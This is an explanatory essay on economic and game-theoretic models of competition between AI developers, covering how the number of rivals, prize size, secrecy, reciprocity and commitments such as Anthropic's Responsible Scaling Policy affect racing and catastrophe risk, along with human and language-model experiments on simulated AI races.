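Enmity is easier to change than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give part of an enormous prize to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the pledge covers half of the prize, and firms consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls from 1 to an effective 0.625. In the fierce setting with public capabilities, this cuts the risk from 53 to 38 percent with three teams, and from 82 to 71 percent with ten. Ten teams with the pledge therefore still run a higher risk than three teams without it.

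### When one reckless team can win

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reduces each team's choice to being safe or unsafe. An unsafe team works v times as fast as a safe one, so it always finishes first, but with probability p it has a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

When the prize is large and close, the teams do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe, provided that

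p > 1 − 1/v

If skipping safety makes a team 50 percent faster, the threshold is 33 percent. But a strategy can be better for everyone without spreading. For safety to win out through imitation, the risk of a setback has to satisfy

p > 1 − 1/(n × Hₙ × v)

where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n. The sum comes from the ways in which unsafe teams can share the prize. An unsafe team gets all of it if the others are safe, half if one other is unsafe, and so on down to 1/n. A safe team gets something only if all the others are safe too, and then it gets just 1/n.

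| Teams | Setback risk above which all do better being safe | Setback risk above which safety spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between the two thresholds, teams become unsafe even though all of them would do better if none did. Each additional team widens this range. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include somebody reckless, which is also why weakest-link problems are harder in large groups.

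The 33 percent threshold is based only on the teams' own payoffs. Including harm to the public would make caution worthwhile at much lower risks. The result also depends on the prize being close. If the race is long enough that income earned during the race matters more than the final prize, safe teams usually do better, because being first is worth less to them than avoiding setbacks.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

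In these models, teams race because they want to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms may also race when they would rather nobody won. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first.

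When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. The industry therefore moves faster and spends less on safety, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, that risk is so high that achieving AGI has negative expected value, even for the winner.

An example with invented figures shows why firms might continue anyway. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, whoever causes it. With two firms, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, so building AGI is worth 70 − 30 = 40 to the winner. With four firms, the chance is 60 percent, so building it is worth 40 − 60 = −20. A firm with no rivals wouldn't build AGI at that level of risk. But if three others are going to race regardless, a firm that stays out expects to lose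 60. If it races, it faces the same expected loss from catastrophe but has a one in four chance of a prize with an expected value of 40, so it expects to lose 50.

All four firms would be better off if none of them raced. The potential harm doesn't stop them because each firm would suffer it whether or not it raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in AGI races, too, a shared catastrophe cancels out when each competitor compares racing with holding back. It cancels out completely only if the competitor's own choice doesn't affect the risk. If the fourth firm's entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 60 percent, the firm would expect to lose 50 even if it stayed out, so only the additional 10 would count against entering.

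This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions on development. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that applied to all of them would let each slow down without losing the race to a rival.

Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources let firms increase both speed and safety when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but make the race more dangerous when there are more.

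One firm's restraint can have more effect in this paper than in *Racing to the Precipice*. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of this paper's three authors work, explains that if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. All of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the company could quietly speed up again.

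### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates dilution from racing pressure and calculates the effect of each. Its model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer always spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

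Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime, and each month of research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 8 percent. Delay also lengthens the time spent with dangerous models, so if safety researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only add to the risk.

Let V be the amount by which total hazard falls if every developer takes one more month. A common rule should keep adding months as long as V is at least r, which in this model is the monthly discount rate, meaning the cost of receiving profits a month later. A developer deciding alone requires much more:

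V ≥ nr + κ(n − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The rest is profit that each developer keeps no matter who wins.

The condition comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by delaying for a month. In Gan's main version, each developer creates 1/n of the total hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/n. The developer loses r because its profits come later and, when all developers are level, another κ(n − 1)π/n because its odds in the race get worse. Multiplying the gain and the losses by n gives the hurdle.

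Gan set r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and, for three developers, π at one half. A month's head start then multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start by 2.5. The hurdle of 8.3 percent consists of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for dilution and 7.5 for the contest. Under a rule common to all developers, a month of delay would be justified if it lowered the hazard by only 0.25 percent, about a thirty-third as much.

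| Field | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 racing developers | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

A fifth developer makes no difference to these results, because four already spend as much on capability as the model allows.

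Dilution and the contest do far more damage together than separately. If the prize went to a random developer regardless of speed, three developers would devote 0.33 percent of their computing power to capability and the risk would be 12 percent. If the contest remained but each developer counted all the hazard from its own research, they would devote 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent. With both dilution and the contest, they devote 50 percent. A developer whose delay removes only a third as much hazard needs three times as strong a reason to delay, and this also multiplies the incentive to win the prize.

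These numbers are scenario assumptions, and nobody has estimated them from data. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability and then chose κ to produce that result. The model can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed, but it can't show that the contest drives real developers.

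The results are also sensitive to κ. Halving it lowers the risk with three developers from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing a developer does. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why a head start might be worth a lot: user data helps improve the next model, a company's best models help its engineers build better ones, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has adapted to their habits. But the top-ranked developers changed places several times in 2026, which suggests that an early lead doesn't decide the winner.

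Gan's comparison changes if the risk from racing is smaller. When that risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and dilution accounts for somewhat more of the gap than the contest does. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and dilution alone would push three developers past the assumed speed, so the model can explain the race without the contest.

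### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also calculated what happens when one of three developers slows down and the other two choose their best response. The first four columns of the table are Gan's results. The last two columns show approximate changes in expected value, worked out from Gan's payoff formula, which combines the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the date of arrival and the odds of winning the prize.

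| Restrained developer's capability spending | Rivals' capability spending | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three did the same | Change in restrained developer's value | Change in each rival's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all race) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | −1% | +40% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | −3% | +60% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | −20% | +110% |

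In the last row, one developer slows to the pace that a common rule would set. The risk falls by 18 points, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. About 14 of those points come from the developer's own lower hazard and about 4 from its rivals slowing down, so leakage is negative. Measured in hazard instead of probability, the rivals' cut is about a quarter as large as the developer's own, which makes leakage about −25 percent. Together, the cuts achieve about 42 percent of the common rule's reduction in hazard. The share is only 27 percent in probability because, as in the earlier examples, a cut in hazard prevents less when much other hazard remains.

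The restrained developer finishes in 69 months while its rivals take about 20, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its better chance of surviving makes up for most of the loss, but its expected value still falls by about a fifth. Each rival's expected value more than doubles.

A developer appears to lose much less from partial restraint. One that cuts its capability spending from 50 to 10 percent finishes ten months later and lowers the risk by 7 points, with almost no loss to itself. This result depends on the assumption that racing is extremely dangerous. If the risk were already low, the developer would gain less from reducing it and would still fall behind in the race.

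If all three companies slowed to the coordinated pace, each would be worth more than three times what it is worth when they race. But any one of them could then gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise would not hold in this model. The White House Accord does not change this result because it leaves each company free to set its own speed.

### Whether rivals slow down or speed up

When one developer slows down, the others become more likely to win. Each extra month of speed helps a rival more as its chance of winning rises toward 50 percent, where a small advantage matters most. But the rival also expects to earn more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and less reason to take risks to improve its odds further.

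Let Π be the value of the prize and B the value that each developer keeps whoever wins. Gan shows that, when the developers start out level, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if

Π/B > n(n − 2)

and makes them speed up if Π/B is smaller. The right-hand side is 0 with two developers, 3 with three, 8 with four and 80 with ten. A single rival therefore always slows down. Nine rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 80 times what each developer would keep without it.

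The next table shows how much a month of extra speed adds to a developer's expected value by improving its odds of winning. It uses Gan's assumption that Π is three times B.

| Number of developers | All level | After one falls out of contention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.7% |

If one of two developers drops out, the race ends. If one of three drops out, the other two have slightly less reason to hurry, although a small slowdown would have had no effect because Π/B is exactly at the threshold. If one of four or more drops out, the rest have slightly more reason to hurry, but in Gan's example with four developers, they can't go faster because they are already at the maximum.

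The number of developers therefore determines whether rivals respond by speeding up or slowing down. With more than two developers, these changes in speed are small, and much weaker than the leakage in Cournot's model. These results assume that each developer chooses its speed once and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead study when two firms that keep watching each other will slow down together.

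### When more rivals do not mean harder racing

In the same table, the share of its value that a developer loses by delaying a month peaks at three developers and then declines, which suggests that an extra rival doesn't always increase the loss from caution. In a crowded field, a developer is unlikely to win even if it hurries, so it has less to lose by waiting. Gan's hurdle keeps rising with n because each developer is responsible for a smaller share of a fixed total hazard, so its delay makes less difference.

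If the hazard each developer adds instead stays the same however many others there are, a month of delay reduces risk by the same amount with any number of developers. The hurdle is then about 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Beyond three, each additional developer makes the others race slightly less hard. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, up to five developers, because each new developer adds its own hazard.

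This second version may be closer to the danger Gan has in mind, that a developer loses control of its own model. A new company training such a model doesn't make anyone else's training safer. If this version fits better, the main problem with a larger field is the danger each newcomer adds, and the effect on how hard each company races is less certain.

Economists have long known of a similar pattern in contests where everyone pays to take part. In the standard version, named after Gordon Tullock, n players compete for a prize worth W. Each chooses how much to spend, x, and wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. If the others spend Y between them, the player's expected profit is W × x/(x + Y) − x. It stops when another unit of spending adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings:

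W × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

When all players spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x and x + Y is nx, so each spends

x = (n − 1)W/n²

For a prize worth 100, the results are as follows.

| Players | Spending by each | Total spending | Fall in total if one withdraws | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | −100% |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 17 | 25% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 88% |

Each player spends less as the field grows, but total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. If this spending creates the danger, a larger field makes the industry more dangerous even though each company spends less. One company's withdrawal also reduces total spending by less in a larger field. With two players, it removes 50 units, because the remaining player can win with almost no effort, but with ten it removes only about 1 unit.

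Tullock's players each put in less effort as their number grows, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* become more careless. A Tullock player loses what it spends whether or not it wins, so a small chance of winning discourages spending. In the other model, a team gains speed by neglecting safety, which hurts it only if it wins, so a small chance of winning gives it less reason to be careful. Frontier developers face both incentives. They must pay for their chips whether or not they win, and they may also shorten tests that would matter only if their model turned out to be dangerous. More rivals might therefore make a company spend more cautiously while testing less thoroughly.

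Competition can even lead firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on another firm's language model, such as travel agencies with an AI chatbot. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake. An agency that prevents such mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which gives it a reason to invest in safety. The supplier of the underlying model may still spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

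Tsoy restricts this result to everyday faults and excludes catastrophes. A catastrophe would ruin the careful firms along with the careless one, so preventing it gives no advantage over a competitor. The fact that competition improves ordinary reliability is therefore weak evidence that it also reduces the risk of losing control of an AI system.

In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every developer publishes all its capability research at once, because nobody can get ahead and speed no longer improves anyone's odds. Dilution disappears too, because all the developers share one frontier and each one's research moves everyone's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion. The developers therefore slow to the pace that a common rule would set, however many there are.

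*Racing to the Precipice* finds that public information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Teams in that model learn only how far ahead their rivals are, whereas developers in Gan's model also receive the research that put those rivals ahead. This difference explains why the two results appear to conflict.

Full publication is an extreme case. If developers published their findings a few months late, each would have a head start for those months, and part of the contest would return. Any developer could also keep its best ideas to itself, which would give the others a reason to do the same. Whatever the developers published would also reach foreign competitors and people who want to misuse it, and Gan's model includes neither group.

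## When rivals answer restraint with restraint

In Gan's model, each developer chooses its speed once, so a rival reacts to a slowdown only because its own odds of winning have changed. Real developers watch one another and can change course every few months. If a rival sees another company wait and decides to wait too, leakage is negative, and restraint lowers the total hazard by more than its direct effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to respond this way to a convincing commitment.

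A rival may follow because it wants the restraint to continue, but also because the restraint is evidence of danger. Delay is expensive, so when a developer holds back a finished model, its rivals have some reason to think its tests found a problem. Suppose rivals put the chance that this kind of model is dangerous at 20 percent, and expect the developer to delay 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. After a delay, they should raise their estimate to 69 percent. If they expect the developer to delay half of its safe models, they should raise it only to 31 percent. A delay is therefore stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a company with a reputation for speed.

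This evidence reaches every rival at once, so it is more valuable when there are more of them. It can also backfire, because a company that withholds a model for being too good at hacking reveals that such a model is possible, much as the release of o1 showed that reasoning models were possible.

Restraint can also show that a safeguard is affordable. If a developer blocks dangerous biology requests and loses 1 percent of its revenue, a rival that had expected to lose 5 percent may copy the safeguard, even if it doesn't care how the first developer behaves in future.

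### How patient developers have to be

Reciprocity does depend on the future. Suppose that as long as all n developers hold back, the industry earns V each period and they split it equally. A developer that breaks ranks takes the whole V once, after which restraint collapses and nobody earns anything. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, allowing for the chance that there is no next period. A developer that keeps holding back expects

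V/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = V / [n(1 − δ)]

Restraint holds if this is at least V, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A defector takes the same V however many developers there are, but it gives up a smaller share when there are more of them. Ten developers therefore have to care much more about the future than two do for mutual restraint to last.

The assumption that a defector takes everything and then earns nothing is extreme. More generally, restraint holds if

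δ ≥ (profit from defecting − profit from restraint) / (profit from defecting − profit after restraint collapses)

In the earlier Cournot market with A at 120, each of the two firms earns 1,800 if both hold back and 1,600 once both return to normal competition. A firm that defects alone earns 2,025. The threshold is therefore 225/425, or about 0.53.

| Number of developers | Lowest δ if a defector takes everything | Lowest δ in the Cournot market |
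|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The number of developers matters in both cases, but less when no single defection can win the whole market.

A period here is the time rivals need to notice a defection and respond. The shorter it is, the more developers can sustain restraint. Suppose a developer values profit a year away at 60 percent of profit today, mostly because the race might be over by then. If rivals take a year to respond, δ is 0.6, and in the stricter version two developers can sustain restraint but three can't. If they take three months, δ is 0.88 and up to eight developers can. If they take a month, up to 23 can.

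Detection also gets harder as the number of developers grows. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing each honest developer in any quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm that quarter is about 10 percent with two developers and 40 percent with ten. If every alarm ended the restraint, it would last about ten quarters on average with two developers and two and a half with ten. Identifying the culprit gets harder too. A jump in chip orders might reveal that some developer is training more than it promised, but an honest developer knows immediately who it is only if there are just two developers.

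As in the Cournot market, retaliation also hurts the firms that kept their word. Here it raises the hazard for everyone, so each developer would rather let another one retaliate. A developer could instead punish only the defector, for example by no longer sharing security research with it, but in a field of ten the defector might get the same research from any of the other eight.

Even very patient developers may fail to hold back. The condition shows when restraint can last, but if each developer expects the others to race, racing is still its best response.

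### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines this problem for exactly two firms. Each can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. Neither firm faces any risk while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both face a risk of disaster that can grow with its distance above the threshold, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Pacing means advancing in step with the threshold.

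This example of the model uses invented figures. Suppose a year of progress at full speed adds 0.6 to the growth rate of a firm's own profit and subtracts 0.4 from its rival's. The threshold moves at half of full speed, the annual discount rate is 0.3, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The table below shows how the two firms behave if they start level at the threshold. The last column, which the next few paragraphs explain, is for firms that can hide their progress for a while.

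| Annual hazard above the threshold | Behaviour if progress is public | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Both race | None |
| 0.12 | Both race or both pace | 6 months |
| 0.15 | Both race or both pace | 15 months |
| 0.20 | Both race or both pace | 35 months |
| Above 0.30 | Both pace | Any |

Each firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year when both race and 0.1 when both pace. Racing therefore adds 0.1 to each firm's growth rate, so both prefer it when the hazard rate is below 0.1 a year. Neither would slow down in exchange for the other doing the same, so there is no restraint to reciprocate. Yet a hazard rate just under 0.1 means about a 9 percent chance of disaster each year. The firms accept this risk because the model includes only their profits, not the harm to everyone else.

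A leader that slows from full speed to half speed gives up 0.3 a year in profit growth but keeps the hazard at zero until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 0.3, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against a rival that never slows down, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between 0.1 and 0.3, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows to the threshold pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. A firm can therefore use restraint to find out whether its rival will cooperate, losing little if it won't.

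If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause and safety would take too long to catch up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. In the example, if the threshold moved at 80 percent of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.04 and 0.12. A developer that shares its safety research could therefore make its rivals more willing to hold back later.

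### Why hidden models weaken pacing

Developers often use their best models internally before anyone outside knows about them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the model is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor risk.

During the lag, a firm that has promised to pace can race without its rival noticing. If the threshold moves at half speed, a year of secret racing builds a lead worth six months of progress at full speed. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't catch up with a firm that is also at full speed. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable. In the example, firms facing a hazard of 0.12 can keep pacing only if the lag is six months or less.

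With any lag at all, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, including those above 0.3. Under secrecy, both firms may therefore race even when they would have paced with full information.

The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag. This gives a developer a selfish reason to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done. But a developer that lets them in removes only its own opportunity to cheat. It can't trust that its rivals are pacing until they let evaluators in too.

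### From two firms to many

A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines the simpler question of when each of two firms will stop developing for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes past the point where a firm would choose to stop if its rival were not developing.

With perfect information, this result extends to any number of firms, so a larger field does not keep them from stopping together. Once all the others have stopped, the last firm still running wants to stop too. The firm before it can therefore stop without fear of being left behind, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

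The chain depends on firms detecting a stop quickly and trusting that their rivals are willing to stop. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps adding to the hazard. If it is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Every equilibrium has this outcome if each firm thinks the other is sufficiently likely to be the kind that never stops.

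Fudenberg and Koh analyse slow detection and distrust only for two firms, but distrust is probably a bigger problem in a larger field. In their model, the hazard depends on the most advanced firm, so a single firm that never stops can sustain it. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of never stopping, the chance of facing at least one such firm is 5 percent with one rival and 37 percent with nine.

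Faster detection doesn't always help, either, because it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting until the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in detection can therefore make both firms delay, and only a larger one makes them willing to stop immediately.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. The name comes from hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can catch a rabbit alone.

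*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the answer depends on the chance of disaster. In its model, two parties decide whether to build superintelligence. The winner gains W and the loser loses W, and each is equally likely to win if both build. With probability q, the winner loses control of its system and both parties lose D. If neither builds, both get zero. A party whose rival holds back therefore gets (1 − q)W − qD from building, which is negative when

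q > W/(W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. The table shows the payoffs above and below it, with W = 1 and D = 9.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Payoff if q is 5% | Payoff if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Builds while rival holds back | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Holds back while rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

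At 5 percent, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt at 20 percent, where building is better only if the rival builds too.

The essay responds to people such as Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. This would be about right if winning were as good as losing control is bad. One commenter suggests it might be for some leaders, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Most people would probably regard human extinction as much worse than losing that chance, which lowers the threshold.

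How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust restraint requires. At 20 percent risk, a party should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will too. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the party would need to be 62 percent sure. As in the weakest-link experiments, a larger field requires more trust. With nine rivals and otherwise the same payoffs, there would need to be a 44 percent chance that all nine hold back, so if they choose independently, the party would have to be 91 percent sure of each one.

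If one party visibly holds back before the other chooses, the result depends on the type of game. In the stag hunt, the second party does best by also holding back, so the first party's restraint removes the whole risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second party builds anyway, which leaves the first worse off than if both had built. Restraint can still work in the prisoner's dilemma if the parties expect to meet again or if a common rule changes the payoffs.

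Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument about governments. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, the United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises would bind states whose survival was at stake, so they put more weight on verification.

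The heads of two AI companies have said they would support a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh report that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. This doesn't settle the dispute, because people in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a race. We still don't know whether they would keep to the pause if they could win by secretly breaking it.

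Developers may also be playing different games if they estimate the risk differently. With the figures in the table, a company that puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent will match its rivals' restraint, while one that puts it at 5 percent will take advantage of it.

### Matching and leading in the laboratory

Many people partly match others' restraint. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game once in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token put in the group account paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenters used one randomly chosen member's answers to set that member's actual contribution, so the answers had real consequences.

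Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these 22 matched the others' contributions exactly, and most of the remaining 18 gave less than the others did. About 30 percent of the students gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Another 14 percent matched contributions up to about ten tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that cooperation among such people would spiral downwards if they played repeatedly, as it does in most public goods experiments.

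How fast cooperation declines depends on what people are matching. Suppose one player never gives, and everyone else gives the average of what the others gave in the previous round. After five rounds, the willing players give 3 percent of their original amount in a group of three, but 55 percent in a group of ten, because one free rider lowers the average less in a larger group. Frontier developers may pay more attention to the fastest rival than to the average one. In that case, one company that refuses to slow down could end the restraint at once, however many developers there are.

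In other experiments, one player contributes first while the rest watch. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) combined the results of many such studies and found that leaders significantly increased total contributions. Followers gave about 79 percent of what the leader gave, so leaders gained less than followers did. Another meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023), found that the effect lasted over time and was larger in bigger groups.

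More followers can help a leader. In a game like the one in Zurich, a player who keeps all 20 tokens while nobody else gives ends up with 20. If a leader gives all 20 and every follower gives 79 percent as much, the leader ends up with 14 in a pair, 21 in a group of three, 27 in a group of four and 65 in a group of ten. The leader therefore comes out ahead only with at least two followers. If the members instead divide a fixed total return of 1.6 per token, the leader ends up with 27 in a group of four and 26 in a group of ten, so a larger group no longer helps.

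This is encouraging for a developer that hopes to set an example. But these games, like the earlier ones, have no prize for being first, so a follower can't overtake the leader.

### Two experiments on AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each player running a company that had a reason to overtake the other. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Once five rounds had been played, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so races lasted about nine rounds on average.

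The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

In a nine-round race with a 60 percent maximum, two players would each earn 59 if both always chose safe development, but would expect only about 27 if both always chose unsafe development. Against a rival who was always safe, a player who chose unsafe development once would win the whole prize and expect about 103. Even a tiny lead was therefore very valuable, as it is in *Racing to the Precipice*.

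The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Patterns were clearer in exploratory analyses of 338 participants. Among players who were level with their rival and had just been safe, those whose rival had just been unsafe were more likely to be unsafe next. The estimated effect would raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe development to about 65 percent.

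Despite the paper's title, the experiment gives weaker evidence that falling behind makes people reckless than that they respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own. When both players had just been safe, each step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, which may not show what caused a player's next choice.

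It can't show the effect of adding competitors because every race had two players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to more companies, but with language models as the players. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races with three, four or five companies.

| Model | Unsafe choices, 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
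| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The differences between the models are far larger than any effect of group size. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If everyone was safe, each company earned 0.33 units per round with three companies, earned nothing with four and lost 0.2 with five. A model might therefore have become less careful because safety earned less, rather than because it had more rivals.

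Under neutral instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When told to be a risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues think this is probably because the leading companies had got ahead by making unsafe choices. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

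It's also unclear how well such models understand the game. In a separate test, a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. For the two OpenAI models, instructions about risk mattered more than a company's position in the race. Across the seven models given these instructions, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

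## Commitments that depend on rivals, and the training pauses of 2026

Players in these experiments can only watch what their rivals do, but AI companies can also say in advance how they will act. An unconditional promise, such as not to train a certain kind of model until the company can protect the weights, binds the company whatever its rivals do. A conditional commitment applies only if rivals meet a stated condition, such as having stopped too. A statement of intent, such as "we would consider pausing", commits the company to nothing, although ignoring it later could be embarrassing.

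More rivals weaken both conditional and unconditional promises to hold back. Suppose each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back. A promise to hold back if all rivals do then applies 80 percent of the time with one rival and 13 percent with nine. An unconditional promise always applies, but with nine rivals there is an 87 percent chance that at least one carries on while the company waits, so the company is more likely to want to get out of its promise.

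### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that the company would not train or deploy more dangerous models without adequate safeguards and would have to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic called these "if-then" commitments, and the condition was the capability of its own models. Rivals mattered only in exceptional cases. For example, the October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival had reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

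The policy did lead to costly safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that in May 2025 it activated stricter protections at a reasonable cost, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It also says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

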